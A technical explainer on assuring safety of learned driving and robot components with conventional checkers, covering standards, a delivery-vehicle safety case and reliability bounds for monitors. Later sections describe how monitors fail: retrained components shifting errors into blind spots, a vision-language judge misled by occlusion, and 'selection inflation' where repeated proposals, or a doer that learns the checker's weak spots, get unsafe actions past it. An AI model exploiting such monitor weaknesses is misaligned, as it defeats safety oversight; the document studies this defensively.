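The fallback also needs attention. Törngren and colleagues note that simply stopping could be very risky in the left lane of a motorway or in a tunnel, so the fallback may have to steer the car to the side of the road. They also want the car to move to a safe state if the checker fails.

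### Showing that the two parts are independent

Engineers who split a requirement must carry out a dependent-failure analysis. They look for common causes, which would make both parts fail, and for cascading failures, in which one part's failure brings down the other. For the delivery vehicle, they might ask about:

- Shared resources: could one flat battery stop both computers?
- Shared inputs: do the doer and checker both rely on the same camera or map?
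- Surroundings: could heat or water disable both computers because they are in the same box?
- Identical parts: do both computers use the same processor, with the same design flaw?
- Communication: could the doer flood the data network and delay the checker's braking command?
- Shared development: did one team write both programs from the same mistaken requirement?

The analysts must show that each shared cause of failure is implausible or name a measure that controls it. For example, if both computers draw on one battery, the brakes could be designed to apply automatically when the power fails. The judgement is qualitative, because ISO 26262 sets no numerical threshold for sufficient independence. The analysts must separately estimate how often the remaining shared causes will occur.

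Running two copies of the doer would not help much. Törngren and colleagues point out that duplication does not solve the assurance problem, makes common-cause failures hard to deal with, and raises the question of what to do when the copies disagree. They prefer a simpler checker that uses different methods, ideally based on physical models that engineers can understand.

They also want the doer and checker to be designed coherently, so that the checker steps in when it should and not otherwise. These two aims conflict. If the checker used the doer's view of the road, it would avoid many needless interventions, but it would also miss any obstacle missing from that view.

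### Engine control: the E-Gas concept

Carmakers have used this kind of split for decades in ordinary engines. In a modern car no cable connects the accelerator pedal to the engine. A computer reads the pedal and decides how much torque to produce, so a software fault could make the car surge forward. A working group of German carmakers agreed on a standard protection against this, the E-Gas monitoring concept, which has three levels:

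1. Level 1 runs the engine. It works out the torque to deliver from the pedal position and many other inputs, and controls the throttle, fuel and ignition.
2. Level 2 is the checker. It calculates the highest torque that the pedal position could justify, estimates the torque the engine is actually producing, and intervenes if the second figure stays above the first.
3. Level 3 checks the computer. A separate chip regularly sends test questions to the main processor, which must return the right answers on time. If it does not, the chip can switch off the throttle's power stage without the processor's help.

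Suppose a driver presses the pedal lightly, and Level 2 calculates that this justifies at most 120 newton-metres of torque. If the engine produces 180, Level 2 cuts the torque within a fraction of a second. This check doesn't depend on why Level 1 set the torque to 180, or on whether 95 would have given better fuel economy than 100. If a carmaker rates unwanted acceleration as ASIL B, Level 1 can be QM(B) and Level 2 ASIL B(B).

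Level 3 exists because Levels 1 and 2 usually run on the same processor, and a fault in that processor could corrupt both. The designers accepted the shared processor and added a measure against its failure, which is what a dependent-failure analysis requires.

A learned engine controller could take over Level 1 without much change to this argument. The argument is harder to extend to a learned driver, because E-Gas has two advantages that driving lacks: a short formula gives the permissible torque, and an engine that delivers too little torque is usually safe.

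### Documents written for AI

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (TR 5469, 2024) explicitly covers conventional safety functions that protect people from AI-controlled equipment. It grades uses of AI by how directly they affect the safety function. A learned doer under a conventional checker would normally be at usage level C, which is for AI outside the safety function that can still affect it, for instance by making it act more often. A neural network inside the checker would be at level A, which has much stricter requirements.

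ISO/IEC TR 5469 is a technical report, which contains advice but no requirements, so nobody can claim to comply with it. The British Standards Institution's catalogue lists it as current. A three-part technical specification, TS 22440, is due to replace it and can contain requirements. ISO/IEC's proposed scope for Part 2 again includes conventional safety functions around AI. Part 3 will contain examples, and the comment period on its committee draft closed on 11 April 2026, according to the ISO/IEC project record.

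For cars, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800 in December 2024. It extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI components, with guidance on their safety requirements, data, testing and assurance arguments. The guidance matters most when a learned component has a safety requirement of its own, such as a network that finds pedestrians for the checker. ISO/PAS 8800 is a publicly available specification (PAS), which is provisional, and its first review is due in 2027.

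UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products whose third edition dates from March 2023, is based on the safety case. The developer must work through long lists of topics and known pitfalls, and either address each one in the safety case or explain why it does not apply. The standard does not prescribe an architecture or set a pass mark for road tests, so the credit given to a doer-checker pair depends on how well the developer's argument supports it.

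The closest thing to a standard for Simplex is ASTM F3269, an aviation standard that applies the same arrangement to aircraft containing a "complex function" that nobody can certify by ordinary means. ASTM first published it for drones in 2017 and widened it to other aircraft in 2021. Under ASTM's five-year cycle, the 2021 edition is due for review in 2026.

Unlike these documents, the UN regulation on automated driving will become a condition for selling cars in many countries, but it is not in force yet. UN News expected it to take effect about a month after the June vote, but the treaty procedure takes longer. The United Nations (2026) circulated the draft, Regulation No. 185, on 30 July. It counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of the treaty's parties object within six months, by the end of January 2027. A UN official quoted in The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving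 cars, says UN* (2026) also expected it to take effect in January 2027.

The Straits Times also reports that the United States, Canada and China do not belong to this treaty. They voted to add the same rules to a separate agreement, under which countries do not have to recognise one another's approvals.

The regulation requires a system to drive at least as well as a competent human driver. This applies to the whole vehicle, so a developer must show more than that the checker prevents collisions. The regulation covers passenger vehicles, goods vehicles and some light four-wheelers, according to the GlobalAutoRegs entry. A delivery van would count as a goods vehicle, but according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Regulatory fitness for Automated Driving Systems*, a small delivery robot may need a new category.

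### A complete argument for the delivery vehicle

None of these documents contains a finished safety case. The Adelard templates of Bloomfield and colleagues, written for a British defence laboratory, come closer. In their template for a monitored component, the top claim rests on three subclaims, about the learned component, the guards that watch it and the recovery action. A "side claim" justifies inferring the top claim from the subclaims. Bloomfield and colleagues consider this structure ordinary and say the real difficulty lies in the side claim.

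They distinguish three kinds of guard. A behaviour guard compares the component's inputs and outputs with known limits, much as the delivery vehicle's checker compares each command with the stopping distance. An environment guard detects conditions the system wasn't designed for, such as rain or darkness. A health guard looks for signs that the learned component is performing poorly. For example, it might make many small changes to the parts of an image that most affect a network's output, and count how often the output stays the same.

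Health guards are the hardest to rely on. Bloomfield and colleagues note that a network may give the same stable answer to many kinds of unfamiliar input, so testing for stability would not reveal that the vehicle had entered unfamiliar surroundings. Engineers can instead train the network to report its confidence, but they must then set a new threshold whenever the network changes. The argument below does not rely on a health guard and, like the templates, keeps machine learning out of the checker.

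The vehicle is the one that needed 12.2 metres to stop from 8 m/s. The argument covers one hazard, and a full safety case would need similar branches for others, such as moving people and junctions.

The top claim is that the vehicle hits a stationary obstacle at most once in 100,000 hours of driving on its mapped routes, on dry roads, at no more than 8 m/s.

The argument is that the doer needs the monitor's intervention at most once in 100 hours, and at most one intervention in 1,000 fails. Multiplying these rates gives at most one collision in 100,000 hours.

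**Subclaims and evidence.**

1. The doer needs rescuing at most once in 100 hours. The evidence is a count of the checker's justified interventions during supervised driving.
2. No command reaches the motor or steering except through the checker. The evidence is the wiring diagram, together with tests in which engineers make the doer send commands directly.
3. The checker finds each obstacle, overstates its distance by no more than 1 metre, and decides within 0.1 seconds. The evidence is a set of sensor trials, a review of the code and a worst-case timing analysis.
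4. The fallback starts braking within 0.3 seconds and slows the vehicle by at least 4 m/s². Standing still is a safe state everywhere on the routes. The evidence is brake tests with a full load on the steepest slope, regular inspections, and a survey of the routes.
5. No plausible single cause makes the doer drive at an obstacle and also stops the checker or fallback from working. The evidence is the dependent-failure analysis.
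6. The vehicle seldom meets an obstacle or situation that the engineers failed to list. The evidence comes from the limits on its routes and from records of surprises during trials.

The **side claim** is that if all six subclaims hold, so does the top claim. The cycle-by-cycle proof for Simplex and a test of the whole chain together support it. In the test, the vehicle stops in time in each of about 3,000 staged rescues.

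A target of one collision in 100,000 hours only just meets SIL 1. The ASIL D target for random hardware failures alone is a thousand times stricter. Tests on this scale could not demonstrate such a low failure rate, so a manufacturer that needed ASIL D would have to base most of its confidence on how rigorously it built the checker.

The engineers then look for defeaters, which are reasons why the argument might be wrong. A *rebutting* defeater is a reason to think that a claim is false, such as a brake test that reached only 3.5 m/s². An *undercutting* defeater weakens the support for a claim without showing that the claim is false, such as evidence that the test obstacles were unusually easy to see. Bloomfield and colleagues collected many defeaters at workshops with outside experts, and several of the defeaters below are adapted from theirs.

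| Defeater | Subclaim | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| A retrained doer makes more mistakes than the old one | 1 | Count interventions again before release, and keep counting in service |
| A busy checker misses its deadline | 3 | The motor controller brakes if no approval arrives within the cycle |
| The test obstacles were easier than those that cause real mistakes | 3 | Replay situations in which the doer actually made dangerous proposals |
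| Rain starts during a trip and halves the braking | 4 | A rain sensor makes the checker brake at 20.2 metres, and the vehicle ends its trip |
| Needless braking causes a crash from behind | 4 | Measure how often it happens, and add a branch for this hazard |
| The doer and checker both overlook a glass door | 5 | Give the checker a radar or ultrasonic sensor of its own |

An answer can create more work for the engineers. The rain sensor becomes part of the checker, so they must show that it works and decide what happens when it fails. A new radar sensor may cause its own false alarms. If no answer is good enough, the engineers can narrow the claim, for instance by taking the street with the glass door off the route. Bloomfield and colleagues also allow the engineers to accept some dependence between the two parts if they lower their confidence to match.

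The sixth subclaim is the hardest to defend. Suppose a ladder sticks out from a parked lorry, above the height at which the checker's sensor scans. Even if the code is correct and nothing has broken, the vehicle drives into the ladder if the doer overlooks it too. The engineers can review recordings from the trials for obstacles that the checker missed. If they find none in 1,000 hours, they can say with 95% confidence that the vehicle meets such an obstacle less than once in about 330 hours. The top claim is about 300 times stricter, so the argument also needs evidence that the doer usually avoids obstacles that the checker cannot see.

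## How likely is it that the component and its checker fail together?

The delivery vehicle's argument multiplies how often the doer needs rescuing (at most once in 100 hours) by how often the checker fails in a rescue (at most once in 1,000). This is valid only if the second number holds in the situations where this doer goes wrong. The 3,000 staged rescues measure how the checker performs in situations the engineers chose. If the doer mostly goes wrong where obstacles are hard to see, the checker may do worse there than on the test track.

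The engineers could restrict the checker's tests to the doer's real mistakes, but at one mistake per 100 hours, collecting 3,000 of them would take 300,000 hours of driving. By the rule for clean test records, 300,000 hours without a collision would demonstrate the top claim without any argument about the checker. Littlewood and Povyakalo (2013) likewise argue in *Conservative reasoning about the probability of failure on demand* that, for two-part systems in general, assessing the dependence between the parts seems as hard as measuring the whole system.

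### Why the two probabilities do not multiply

A demand is any situation that the doer or the checker must handle to prevent harm. Suppose that 1% of demands are hard, perhaps because the sun is low or the obstacle is made of glass. The doer and the checker each fail on a tenth of the hard demands and never on the others, so each has an overall failure probability of 0.01 × 0.1 = 10⁻³. If their failures on hard demands are independent, both fail on 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 of hard demands, and so on 0.01 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁴ of all demands. This is a hundred times the 10⁻⁶ obtained by multiplying their overall failure probabilities.

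In this example, neither the doer nor the checker influences the other, and their failures are independent on any particular hard demand. But a failure of the doer is evidence that the demand was hard, so the checker fails on one in ten of the demands where the doer has failed, compared with one in 1,000 overall.

Eckhardt and Lee described this effect in 1985 for programs written by separate teams. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to teams that use different methods. They define a difficulty function for each method: θ_A(x) is the probability that a program developed by method A fails on demand x, and θ_B(x) is the same for method B. For a randomly selected demand X, their result is

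P(both fail) = E[θ_A(X)] × E[θ_B(X)] + Cov(θ_A(X), θ_B(X)),

where E is the average over demands, weighted by how often each occurs. The first term is the simple product. The second, the covariance, is positive if the demands that are hard for one program tend to be hard for the other. In the example, the product is 10⁻⁶ and the covariance is 9.9 × 10⁻⁵.

If both teams use the same method, the covariance becomes the variance of a single difficulty function, which cannot be negative. Their programs will then, on average, fail together more often than the product of their individual failure probabilities, unless every demand is equally hard. If the teams use different methods, the covariance can be zero or negative. The table uses the same numbers as the example, but different demands are hard for each of the two parts.

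| Share of the doer's hard demands that are also hard for the checker | Both fail on | Compared with the product |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1 demand in 10,000 | 100 times |
| Half | 1 in 20,000 | 50 times |
| A tenth | 1 in 100,000 | 10 times |
| A hundredth | 1 in 1,000,000 | Equal |
| None | No demands | Below it |

Multiplying the two parts' failure probabilities is safe only if almost no demands are hard for both. Giving the checker its own radar helps, especially against broken sensors. But Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, warn that using different sensors does not guarantee that design faults in the programs processing their readings will be independent.

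Experiments support the model. Knight and Leveson had 27 programs written separately to one specification and ran each on a million test cases. The programs failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Systems in which three programs voted were still about ten times as reliable on average as single programs, although some of these trios were less reliable than some single programs. Littlewood and colleagues also describe an experiment with an arrangement closer to Simplex, in which a check on the main program's output could trigger a switch to a second program. This arrangement prevented about 70% of the main program's failures.

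None of this lets engineers calculate the probability that a new component and its checker will fail together. To estimate the two difficulty functions, they would need many programs developed by each method, and the result would be an average that might not apply to the two programs they have.

### A checker that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, found a way to multiply probabilities for the two channels. Their work grew out of the assessment of the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England in the early 1990s. Sizewell B has two protection systems, either of which can shut the reactor down. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody thought it plausible to claim that its software had no faults, and the requirement was a failure probability no worse than 10⁻³. The secondary system is hard-wired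 and so much simpler that an assessor might believe, without being certain, that its design has no faults.

Littlewood and Rushby call such a component "possibly perfect". A perfect component will never fail, however long it is in service, where failure means violating a critical safety property, such as the requirement to stop before an obstacle. Perfection therefore differs from correctness, which engineers judge against a written specification that may be wrong. Littlewood and Rushby leave out hardware breakdowns for simplicity, so a real safety case has to account for them.

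A particular checker is either perfect or not, so Littlewood and Rushby consider all the programs that the same development process might have produced for the same problem. They define the probability of imperfection as the share of those programs that are not perfect.

Let p_A be the probability that the doer fails on a randomly selected demand, and p_B the probability that the checker is imperfect. The derivation treats both as known:

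1. If the doer succeeds, the system does not fail. If the checker is perfect, the system does not fail either. That leaves one case, in which the doer fails and the checker is imperfect, so P(system fails) = P(system fails | doer fails, checker imperfect) × P(doer fails and checker imperfect).
2. Nobody knows how often an imperfect checker would fail along with the doer. Assume the worst, that it always does. The first factor is then 1.
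3. The second factor equals P(doer fails | checker imperfect) × p_B. Imperfection is a fixed property of the checker and does not vary from one demand to the next. Learning that the checker is imperfect therefore gives no information about whether the present demand is a hard one, and the probability that the doer fails is still p_A.
4. It follows that P(system fails) ≤ p_A × p_B.

If the doer fails on one demand in 1,000 and there is a 1% chance that the checker is imperfect, the pair fails on at most 10⁻³ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁵ of demands.

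This product remains valid even when some demands are harder than others, because only one of its two factors depends on the particular demand. However, the third step requires the component to have been developed separately from the checker, since a component trained against an imperfect checker might learn to fail where the checker cannot detect it.

Even a very good checker does not improve the bound if it is known to fail sometimes. The checker in the example of hard demands certainly fails sometimes, so its p_B is 1 and the bound is 10⁻³, no better than for the doer alone. A checker known to fail once in a million demands would give the same bound.

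Littlewood and Rushby also allow for causes that defeat both parts, such as a misunderstood safety requirement. They give such causes a probability C and assume that the system then fails with certainty. The bound becomes

C + (1 − C) × P_A × P_B.

The assessor excludes such common causes when estimating P_A and P_B. Littlewood and Rushby suggest 10⁻⁵ for C, the limit that British nuclear guidance recommends for claims about common-cause faults. With the numbers above, the total is about 2 × 10⁻⁵. Lowering P_A and P_B to 10⁻⁴ each would reduce their product to 10⁻⁸, but the total would still be about 10⁻⁵. A dependent-failure analysis like the one in ISO 26262 can support a low value for C, but Littlewood and Rushby doubt that assessors could easily justify a value below 10⁻⁵.

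### Missed and needless interventions

The protection systems at Sizewell wait for something to go wrong in the reactor. A doer that drives a vehicle is working all the time and may create the danger itself. Littlewood and Rushby analyse this case separately, as a "monitored architecture", using failure rates per hour. The monitor can make two kinds of error. It can fail to intervene when the doer violates a safety requirement (a Type 1 failure), or it can intervene when nothing is wrong (Type 2). Their bounds are

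rate of missed interventions ≤ M₁ + F_A × P₁

rate of needless interventions ≤ M₂ + F₂ × P₂

F_A is the rate at which the doer violates safety requirements. P₁ and P₂ are the probabilities that the monitor is imperfect in each respect, and F₂ is the rate at which it would raise false alarms if it were imperfect. M₁ and M₂ cover mechanisms that the doer and monitor share, such as a sensor.

For the delivery vehicle, F_A is one violation in 100 hours. If P₁ is 10⁻³, the vehicle misses at most one necessary intervention in 100,000 hours, plus M₁. This is the same figure as in the earlier argument, but the engineers now need 99.9% confidence that the checker's design has no flaw that could ever make it miss one of the doer's mistakes, rather than knowledge of how the checker performs on the doer's real mistakes.

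Needless interventions are hard to keep rare because a monitor can raise a false alarm at any time, whereas it can miss an intervention only when the doer has gone wrong. If a false alarm could do serious harm, Littlewood and Rushby think P₂ may have to be as low as 10⁻⁶. A P₂ of about 10⁻³ may be enough if tests show that even an imperfect monitor would raise false alarms at only about that rate. To compare designs, Littlewood and Rushby multiply the rate of each type of error by the harm it does and add the results. For the delivery vehicle, the harm from a needless stop includes the risk of a crash from behind.

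Two incidents on Airbus aircraft illustrate the two errors. In February 2005, an A340 flying from Hong Kong to London lost two engines because a faulty computer had failed to refill the tanks feeding them, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. A separate device monitored the fuel level, but the warning computer discarded its alarm unless both fuel-control computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby suggest the designers probably added this condition to avoid false alarms.

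In May 1997, the pilots of an American Airlines A300 were trying to recover from a series of stalls when their instrument screens went blank. A monitor had received accurate readings of roll rates above 40 degrees per second. Its designers had considered such rates physically implausible, so the monitor treated the readings as a sign of a faulty data connection and triggered a reset.

The A300's monitor did what its designers had specified, so in that sense it did not fail, but they had chosen a poor sign of the fault they wanted to detect. Littlewood and Rushby argue that perfection is the wrong measure for such a choice, because a sign may work well in some situations and badly in others, so engineers must estimate how often it misleads and count that separately. For the A340, Littlewood and Rushby would have monitored how the fuel was distributed among the tanks, which would have given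 a much earlier warning and probably few false ones.

### Where a probability of perfection comes from

Littlewood and Rushby consider values of p_B between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴ credible for a simple component that has been extensively verified. They admit that nobody has experience assessing such probabilities and that they have "little idea" what values assessors would arrive at. They chose 10⁻² for their example because they thought it very conservative.

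The obvious evidence is the verification itself. Rushby, in *On the reliability of Monitored Systems*, notes that the standard for aircraft software sets 57 objectives for software allowed a failure rate of 10⁻⁵ and 66 for software allowed only 10⁻⁹. Most of these objectives concern correctness, and it is unclear why nine more should reduce failures by a factor of 10,000. Rushby's explanation is that verification raises the probability that the software is perfect. A program's failure probability is at most the probability that it is imperfect times the probability that it fails if imperfect, so more verification leads to fewer failures.

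The size of the effect is still unclear. Rushby gives two readings of the record of aircraft software. Verification alone might reduce the probability of imperfection below 10⁻⁹, or it might reduce it only to 10⁻⁴, with the extensive testing that aircraft also undergo contributing another factor of 10⁻³. He does not know which is right. An assessor would need the probability of imperfection, and the two readings differ on it by a factor of 100,000.

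Six of the 27 programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment passed every test, so perhaps 78% were imperfect. This gives a rough estimate of the chance that an ordinary program is imperfect before verification. Verification would have to reduce that chance to 1% to justify the 10⁻² in the example.

Testing adds little confidence that a program is perfect. In the earlier paper *Conservative claims about the probability of perfection of software-based systems*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues studied how the probability of perfection should change as a program runs without failing. Under the most pessimistic assumptions, this probability may not rise at all, even after infinitely many successful tests. A program that fails once in a trillion demands would almost certainly pass any realistic number of tests, as a perfect one would. *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection of a software-based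 system* considers another source of evidence, the operating experience of earlier, similar systems.

### When doubts about the two parts go together

Calculating the bound p_A × p_B requires the true values of both numbers, but assessors have only beliefs about them, and those beliefs may be linked. For example, if the component fails in testing, an assessor may suspect that the developers misunderstood the requirements and therefore trust the checker less as well.

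Suppose an assessor is 99% sure that the developers understood the requirements. If they did, p_A is 10⁻⁴ and p_B is 10⁻³. If they did not, p_A is 0.1 and the checker is certainly imperfect, so p_B is 1. The assessor's average value is then about 1.1 × 10⁻³ for p_A and 1.1 × 10⁻² for p_B. Multiplying these averages gives 1.2 × 10⁻⁵, but the average of the product is 0.99 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.01 × 0.1, or about 10⁻³, which is about 80 times as much. Multiplying the averages gives too low a figure because the assessor's doubts about p_A and p_B coincide, much as failures coincide on hard demands.

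The term C is one way to deal with this, since it puts all the shared doubt into a single number. Littlewood and Povyakalo offer results that need no estimate of how the beliefs are linked. In their best-known result, the assessor multiplies the claims and adds the doubts. If the assessor has doubt α_A that the doer's failure probability is below a, and doubt α_B that the checker's probability of imperfection is below b, then

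P(system failure probability < a × b) > 1 − (α_A + α_B).

Suppose an assessor is 95% confident that the doer fails on less than 10⁻⁵ of demands, and 95% confident that the checker's probability of imperfection is below 10⁻². The assessor can then be at least 90% confident that both fail together on less than 10⁻⁷ of demands.

That leaves up to 10% doubt, and the formula does not limit how bad the system could be if that doubt is justified. Littlewood and Povyakalo also calculate that the highest average failure probability consistent with the same beliefs is about 0.05, because the assessor has not ruled out a 5% chance that the doer always fails and the checker is certain to be imperfect. If the assessor is also certain that p_A is below 10⁻³ and p_B below 10⁻¹, their formula gives about 5 × 10⁻⁶. The result therefore depends heavily on what the assessor can rule out completely, which is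 hard to justify for a learned doer.

Another of their results supports a habit they had noticed among assessors of making each estimate more pessimistic before multiplying. Adding one standard deviation of the assessor's uncertainty to each average is always enough to keep the product from being too low. In the example of the misunderstood requirements, this gives 1.2 × 10⁻³, slightly above the correct 10⁻³.

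### Nearly perfect checkers

Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017), in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, relaxed the requirement that the checker be perfect. They call a checker "quasi-perfect" if its failure probability is below a threshold ε, chosen so low that the checker will probably never fail in its working life. A reactor might need its protection system twice a year for 50 years. For a 99% chance that the system never fails in those 100 demands, ε must be about 10⁻⁴.

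With p_B now the probability that the checker is not quasi-perfect, the bound becomes

P(system fails) ≤ ε × (1 − p_B) + p_A × p_B.

If ε is 10⁻⁶, the earlier example gives about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ instead of 10⁻⁵. The figure is slightly higher, but testing becomes useful again because the program that fails once in a trillion demands now counts as good enough. In one illustration, the assessor starts with a 90% chance that the checker is perfect. After 100,000 tests without failure, the chance that it is imperfect may still be as high as 2.8%, and after ten million it may be no lower. Over the same additional tests, the chance that it is not quasi-perfect falls from at most 2.5% to about one in a million.

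This improvement is less impressive than it looks. After ten million clean tests, the ordinary rule already shows with 95% confidence that the checker fails on fewer than one demand in three million. The pair cannot fail more often than its checker, so by then the doer hardly matters to the claim. Zhao and colleagues' results suggest that quasi-perfection helps mainly when the number of tests exceeds 1/ε, which is 10,000 for the reactor. A fleet of 100 delivery vehicles, each running 3,000 hours a year for ten years, would call on its checkers about 30,000 times, and the same 99% target would require about three million tests.

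A reviewer of the paper doubted that assessors who could not fully describe their beliefs would be more willing to give a few numbers when they might face legal consequences for being wrong. Zhao and colleagues accept that the task remains difficult but say it is much simpler than before. They reply that an assessor who cannot supply even these numbers cannot make a trustworthy claim about the system and should decline to make one.

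### If the checker is too complex to be perfect

Some engineers multiply the two failure probabilities even though the failures may be dependent. Littlewood and Povyakalo met a group working on a protection system that had to fail on no more than 10⁻⁶ of demands. The engineers claimed 10⁻⁴ for one part and 10⁻² for the other, and believed that both figures were pessimistic enough to make up for any dependence. In *Conservative bounds for the pfd of a 1-out-of-2 software-based system* (2013), Littlewood and Povyakalo object that pessimism about each part is very different from dependence between their failures, and that the engineers had not shown that the first outweighed the second.

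They ask the assessor instead for a doubt d, the probability that the two parts fail together more often than independence would imply. If both failure probabilities are known and p_A is the smaller, the system's average failure probability is at most

p_A × p_B × (1 − d) + p_A × d.

The second term assumes that when the doubt is justified, the checker fails every time the doer does. If each part fails on 10⁻³ of demands and d is 10%, the bound is about 10⁻⁴. After 2,000 demands without a failure of the pair, the bound drops to about 2 × 10⁻⁵.

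The weak point is the doubt, d. Littlewood and Miller's model suggests that two parts facing the same hard demands will usually fail together more often than if their failures were independent, and Littlewood and Povyakalo know of no way to claim the opposite with high confidence for a particular pair. With d at 50%, the bound before testing is 5 × 10⁻⁴, only half the failure probability of either part alone. Littlewood and Povyakalo see the method mainly as a way for regulators to work out how small a developer's doubt would have to be for a claim to hold.

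### Which results need a checker that engineers can analyse exhaustively

Littlewood and Povyakalo state that their results about possible perfection do not apply when the component and the checker are both too complex to be called possibly perfect. In practice, a checker qualifies only if engineers can examine its logic completely, either because the logic is very simple or because they can prove that the checker has the required property in every case.

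| Result | Needs exhaustive analysis of the checker? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Littlewood and Miller's covariance formula | No | Nobody can estimate the covariance for a new pair |
| The bound p_A × p_B and its version for monitored systems | Yes | Finding a number for the probability of perfection |
| Multiplying the claims and adding the doubts | Yes | Limiting the damage if the doubts are justified |
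| Quasi-perfection | Yes, to justify some initial chance of perfection | Running enough tests |
| Doubt about independence | No | Justifying a low doubt |

The three results marked "yes" would therefore not help when the checker is a neural network, unless someone could prove that the network never fails in its operational design domain.

The delivery vehicle's checker only partly qualifies. Engineers can exhaustively analyse the rule that compares the measured distance with the stopping distance, but not the task of finding obstacles, as the ladder on the parked lorry shows. If the doer uses the same scanner as the checker, obstacles that the scanner misses belong in M₁. If the doer has its own cameras, the engineers again need the covariance, so they must estimate how often the cameras and the scanner miss the same obstacle.

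## Can the guarantee hold whatever the learned component does?

Developers of self-driving cars keep retraining their networks on data from the road. If they had to redo the safety case each time, the doer-checker pair would save them little work. The proof for Simplex seems not to need redoing, because it does not depend on how the doer picks its commands. But the delivery vehicle's argument also relied on a measured failure rate of at most one rescue in 1,000. That rate may not hold for a retrained doer, which may need rescuing in different situations.

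### A safer driver in a less safe car

Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, looked for this effect in a driving simulator. Their doer was a single neural network that handled everything from perception to steering, and they saved five versions of it during training. Their checker was conventional software with its own lidar, a laser scanner that measures distances. It tracked objects ahead, compared their distance and speed with the car's braking distance, and triggered emergency braking when necessary.

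Each version drove the same 2,400 scenarios, which covered 150 trips, each at four traffic levels with four random variations per level. The network first drove alone until it crashed or arrived. Terrosi and colleagues then replayed every recorded trip with the checker running, but let it brake only in the last two seconds before a crash, so it could prevent crashes but not cause them. Its coverage is the share of the network's crashes that it prevented.

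The table shows how the results changed between version 2 of the network and version 5, which had the most training.

| Traffic | Crashes per km, network alone | Coverage | Crashes per km with the checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.50 → 0.29 | 76% → 57% | 0.120 → 0.125 |
| Twice the pedestrians | 0.48 → 0.32 | 73% → 54% | 0.130 → 0.147 |
| Twice the vehicles | 0.69 → 0.51 | 75% → 60% | 0.173 → 0.204 |
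| Twice as many of both | 0.74 → 0.55 | 74% → 60% | 0.192 → 0.220 |

Without the checker, version 5 crashed 26% to 42% less often than version 2. But with the checker on, the car crashed more often with version 5 in all four kinds of traffic, including 18% more often when there were twice as many vehicles. The 4% increase in normal traffic could easily be chance, since each kind of traffic had only 600 scenarios, but the drop in coverage is too large for that.

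An engineer who measured the coverage with version 2 and assumed it still held for version 5 would have predicted an average of 0.107 crashes per kilometre over the four levels, but the actual figure was 0.174.

The checker made every version of the car safer than it would have been without one. The car also performed far worse than any real product, and Terrosi and colleagues studied only one training run. They present the result as proof that the effect exists and make no claim about how common it is.

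### Why the checker caught less

Coverage depends on the doer as well as the checker, because it is an average over the dangerous situations that the doer gets into. If the doer gets into situations of kind k at a rate r_k, and the checker copes with a share c_k of them, then

crash rate = Σ r_k × (1 − c_k).

Training changes the rates r_k even if nobody modifies the checker. In the following invented example, the checker handles 90% of easy situations and 20% of hard ones.

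| | Easy situations | Hard situations | Coverage | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80 | 20 | 76% | 24 |
| Training removes easy situations only | 20 | 20 | 55% | 18 |
| Training also adds hard situations | 20 | 30 | 48% | 26 |

A fall in coverage is harmless if the doer has merely stopped making mistakes that the checker used to catch. The vehicle becomes less safe only if situations that the checker handles badly become more common, perhaps because a more capable doer drives faster or closer to other vehicles.

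*When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which a monitor missed a larger share of one type of failure but let fewer of those failures through. A simulated robot arm had to place a cube in a tray. The monitor was a vision-language model, which answers questions about images, and it judged from a fixed camera whether each attempt had succeeded. Training raised the arm's success rate from 66.8% to 97.0%. Some attempts failed because the arm was still holding the cube above the tray floor. The monitor wrongly passed 31.1% of these before the training and 50.0% after it. But these failures had become so rare that the wrongly passed ones fell from 5.0% of all attempts to 0.9%.

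The judge had not changed, but more of the remaining failures had the cube below the tray's rim, where the rim hid the gap under the cube from the camera. In a separate test, the judge passed 148 of 160 failures with the cube below the rim and none of 160 with the cube above it. Guan and colleagues trained the arm only on successes that the simulator had confirmed, so training did not reward the arm for fooling the judge.

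These results expose a weakness in the delivery vehicle's safety case. The engineers planned to count the checker's interventions again if a retrained doer might make more mistakes. Version 5 of the simulated driver would have passed that test easily, because it needed fewer interventions. The engineers would also have to measure how many of the new doer's mistakes the checker can handle, and collecting 3,000 such mistakes would take 300,000 hours of driving. Terrosi and colleagues conclude that developers must reassess the whole architecture whenever they change the learned component.

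### When the doer can try again

Simplex checks one command per cycle. Many newer learned components, including planners built on language models, generate several proposals and use one that passes, or try again after a rejection. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) shows that these repeated attempts can defeat a checker whose error rate looks acceptable.

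Suppose that every action on offer is unsafe. The checker tests each proposal with its own noisy simulation, which wrongly passes an unsafe action 5% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of k proposals gets through is

1 − (1 − 0.05)^k.

If a monitor wrongly accepts each unsafe proposal with probability 0.05, independently of the others, the probability that it accepts at least one is 0.05 for one proposal, 0.40 for ten and 0.92 for fifty. Wan and colleagues call this effect selection inflation. It can occur even when the learned component is not adversarial, as long as it keeps proposing different actions until one passes.

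Repeated tries can raise the chance that an unsafe proposal passes, by an amount that depends on how the checker's errors are related. If the checker errs on all the proposals or none, trying again makes no difference. If it never errs on two of them at once, the chances add up, so with a 5% error rate an unsafe proposal is certain to pass within 20 tries. A developer could allow at most 50 tries and reduce the error rate to 0.1% per proposal, which keeps the total chance to at most 5% however the errors are related. But this does not help against a doer that has learned which proposals the checker misjudges, because it can submit one of those first.

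### Certifying the whole set of actions

Wan and colleagues address this by changing what the checker must get right. They call an action viable if it keeps the system safe and the fallback would still work afterward. Before checking any proposal, the checker computes a set of actions that it classifies as viable, and the engineers limit the probability that this set contains even one action that is not.

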